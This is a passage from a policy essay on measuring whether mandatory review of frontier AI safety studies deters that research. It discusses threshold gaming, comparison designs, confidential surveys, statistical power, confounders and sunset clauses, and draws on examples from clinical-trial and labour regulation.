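Some teams will shrink their projects to stay below the review threshold. If the rule covers studies that train a model with more than 10^25 operations, twelve studies just under that limit and one just over it would be suspicious. Comparing the size in each team's first internal plan with the size it chose would show whether the researchers had wanted a larger study.

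The total number of studies can stay about the same while the kind of study changes. *Activation of Investigator-Initiated Clinical Trials with a Pharmaceutical for Cancer Patients* reports that studies to improve drug treatment for children with cancer, run by the German, Austrian and Swiss specialist society, fell from 33 in 2002 to two in 2017. Over the same period, the society's registries, which record what happens to patients without testing a treatment, rose from one to 28, so the combined total fell only from 34 to 30. An AI company could likewise replace experiments on deceptive models with surveys of published work and report nearly as many studies as before.

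### Comparing developers on either side of a threshold

If a rule applies only above a certain size, an evaluator can compare companies just above the threshold with companies just below it. French companies, for example, face extra labour regulations when they reach 50 employees. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and van Reenen, 2023) found that the share of companies that innovate falls just below 50 employees. A company with 48 employees has less reason to develop a product that would make it grow, because growing would subject it to the regulations.

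The French result also illustrates the main bias of this method, which is that companies choose which side of the line to be on. The damage to innovation appeared among companies that the rules did not yet cover, so an evaluator who treated them as an unaffected comparison group might have concluded that regulation encouraged innovation.

The same pattern could appear in frontier AI. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises Anthropic's proposed rules, which would exempt developers below both the revenue and research-spending thresholds. If safety studies count as research spending, a company approaching the research-spending threshold could cut them to stay exempt. An evaluator should therefore watch exempt companies as closely as those subject to the rules.

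The method also needs many firms. An earlier draft of the French study drew on more than 150,000, according to the think tank ITIF (2021), but perhaps only one or two AI developers will be near any threshold in a given year.

### Comparing places that adopt the rule at different dates

When several places adopt the same rule at different times, the late adopters show what might have happened without it. The European directive seemed to offer such a test, since France and the Netherlands applied it two years late. Hartmann compared six countries and found that applications for trials without a commercial sponsor fell from an average of 592 a year to 256 in Britain but rose from 153 to 260 in Italy.

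The same directive can hardly explain both. Italy had also waived fees for academic researchers and put a 5% levy on drug companies' promotional budgets to pay for independent research. When it added an insurance requirement in 2009, its non-commercial trials fell for the first time in nine years. The decline that worried British officials had begun in 2003, before the directive applied. The main source of bias in this method is that places change other policies at the same time, and Hartmann warns that unknown factors of this kind could distort his results.

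State AI laws take effect on different dates, but they mostly cover the same few companies. A developer doesn't keep one safety team for California and another for New York, so no group of researchers stays unaffected while the others adjust. Comparing American developers with Chinese ones would avoid that problem, but those companies differ in almost every other way. Work that moves abroad also distorts the comparison, because it counts as a loss in one place and a gain in the other.

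### Asking researchers in confidence

Only the researchers know which studies they dropped. Kempner (2008), in *The Chilling Effect*, surveyed scientists caught up in a 2003 political dispute, when a list of more than 250 federal grants, mostly for research on sexual behaviour and drug use, circulated in Congress. The National Institutes of Health defended the grants, and nobody lost funding. Even so, of the 82 researchers who replied, 17% had dropped a study or decided not to renew one, and 7% had reframed their work to make it less sensitive. Half had removed words such as "gay" or "needle-exchange" from the titles and summaries of later applications. Because a keyword search of the public grants database would no longer find the reworded work, the survey was hard to check against it.

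Those answers depend on who chose to reply and how well they remembered. Kempner wrote to 162 people two to three years after the events. Three refused because they feared a court might subpoena the data, while eight were keen to take part, so the sample could be biased in either direction. Researchers who resent a rule may also blame it for studies they would have abandoned anyway.

A better survey would ask every year about the previous twelve months, list review as one of several possible reasons for dropping a study, and ask for details of the most recent study the person dropped. This wording would avoid the ambiguity in the World Bank's survey. The law should also protect the answers from subpoena.

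Anonymity is harder to promise at a company with four people working on pathogens. Survey researchers have a partial solution. Each person privately tosses a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and tells the truth if it lands tails. No single "yes" reveals whether that person dropped a study, but about half the group will say "yes" because of the coin. If 60% say "yes", the other ten points come from the half who answered truthfully, so about 20% of that half dropped a study. The coin tosses make this estimate less precise. With 100 respondents, it has a standard error of about ten percentage points.

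### How many studies an evaluator needs

Suppose ten developers each start 40 safety studies a year, and a new rule deters 15% of those studies, so the total falls from 400 to 340. The simplest way to judge whether chance could explain the fall is to assume that studies start independently of one another at a steady average rate (a Poisson process). The standard error of the difference between two such counts is the square root of their sum, here √740, or about 27. The fall of 60 is therefore about 2.2 standard errors, and evaluators conventionally treat anything above two as unlikely to be chance.

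With three developers, the total falls from 120 to 102. The standard error is about 15, so the fall of 18 is only 1.2 standard errors. If the rule had no effect, a fall at least that large would turn up about one time in nine.

The table gives the chance of detecting a real 15% fall. A fall counts as detected if the observed fall exceeds two standard errors. The last column gives the number of years of data needed on each side of the starting date to raise the chance of detection to 80%.

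| Developers | Studies before | Studies after | Standard errors | Chance of detection after one year | Years needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 120 | 102 | 1.2 | 21% | 5.5 |
| 5 | 200 | 170 | 1.6 | 33% | 3.3 |
| 10 | 400 | 340 | 2.2 | 58% | 1.7 |

Even with ten developers, an evaluator would miss the effect about four times in ten. The true miss rate is probably higher, because safety studies don't start independently. A new model may prompt a dozen at once. If studies started or stopped together in groups of four, the standard error would double, and the expected effect with ten developers would drop to 1.1 standard errors.

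The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) graded nine leading developers worldwide, only five of them American. A finding of "no significant change" among five companies would be very weak evidence that a rule is harmless.

One advantage of a small industry is that an evaluator can examine every case. If five developers each drop 20 studies a year and briefly explain why, one person could read all 100 explanations in a week. The evaluator could then interview the team behind each study that review reportedly stopped and ask what the team did instead. This can establish that a particular requirement ended a particular study, which is enough to fix the requirement, though it can't produce a precise percentage of studies deterred.

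### Ruling out other causes

Safety research can fall for reasons unrelated to review. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that publicly available AI research declined between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, which may have been withholding papers from competitors. No frontier AI law was in force then. An evaluator who began counting papers in 2023 could mistake that trend for the effect of a later law.

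Voluntary pauses can hide a deterrent effect. Anthropic and OpenAI both interrupted evaluations in 2026. If New York used that year alone as its baseline, research could appear to grow in 2027 because the companies had resumed normal work, even if the law had deterred some studies.

Growth in the field can also hide a deterrent effect. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), the number of papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, rose from 1,898 in 2020 to 5,286 in 2025. With growth that fast, a rule could stop many safety studies while the total number of safety studies kept rising. Measuring safety work as a share of all research corrects for this, but the share would also fall if a company doubled its spending on product research and left its safety team unchanged. Evaluators therefore need both the total and the share.

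The most useful check is to compare safety studies that need review with those that don't, inside the same company. Suppose reviewed studies fall from 40 to 30, while unreviewed ones fall from 60 to 54. A pause, a budget cut or a rival's launch would probably affect both kinds. The 10% fall in unreviewed studies suggests that reviewed studies would have fallen to 36 anyway, so review accounts for about six of the ten lost studies. This estimate will be too high if researchers redesigned some studies to escape review, since each redesign lowers the reviewed count and raises the unreviewed one. The company's internal plans would help identify these studies.

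### Why a count can miss quality

In August 2018 the director of the National Institutes of Health asked American universities to look into undisclosed foreign funding, and most of the resulting investigations concerned links with China. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) compared 35,140 life scientists who had worked with colleagues in China with 78,086 who had worked only with colleagues in other foreign countries. After 2018, the first group's papers fell by 2.1% relative to the second's, but citations of their papers fell by 10.1%, so a count of papers alone would have missed most of the damage. Scientists told the researchers they had become less willing to start projects with colleagues in China and had turned to other topics, which made them somewhat less productive.

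Counts can also overstate a loss. In a 2021 working paper, Aghion and colleagues estimated that the French rules reduced innovation by about 5.4%, but that the harm was confined to incremental improvements. Companies that still innovated tended to attempt something more radical.

A panel of outside experts could rate a random sample of study plans from before and after the rule, without knowing which period each came from. They could score how serious the hazard was, whether the team used the company's most capable model, and whether the design could have produced unwelcome results. Citation counts would be too slow a measure for a rule about AI models, because citations take years to accumulate.

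### Deciding whether to keep the rule

A sunset clause ends a rule on a fixed date unless legislators renew it, while a scheduled evaluation requires a study by a fixed date but leaves the rule in force. The law authorizing the FDA's review fees expires every five years unless renewed, so Congress has regularly had to reconsider the agency's deadlines along with its funding.

The rule's sunset date should allow enough time to gather the evidence. With five developers, a two-year sunset would expire before anyone could reliably detect a 15% fall. A short sunset also encourages developers to postpone sensitive studies until the rule lapses, and that delay would look like deterrence and strengthen the case for letting the rule lapse.

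Legislators should also decide in advance what each result will lead to, because once the results are in, each side will interpret them in its own favour. For example, the law could move small studies from prior approval to notification if the median decision on them takes more than 45 days. It could require the reviewer to drop or replace a requirement if the number of reviewed studies falls by a quarter relative to unreviewed ones and most interviewees blame that requirement. The evaluation should also count studies that companies began because a reviewer asked for evidence, since a rule can increase safety work, as it sometimes does in Tsoy's model.

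With so few developers, the evidence will most likely be inconclusive. The rule would then end if it had a sunset clause and continue if it had only a scheduled evaluation. A legislature could use a sunset clause for the review of low-risk studies, where wrongly ending the rule would do little harm, and a scheduled evaluation for the review of the most dangerous ones.
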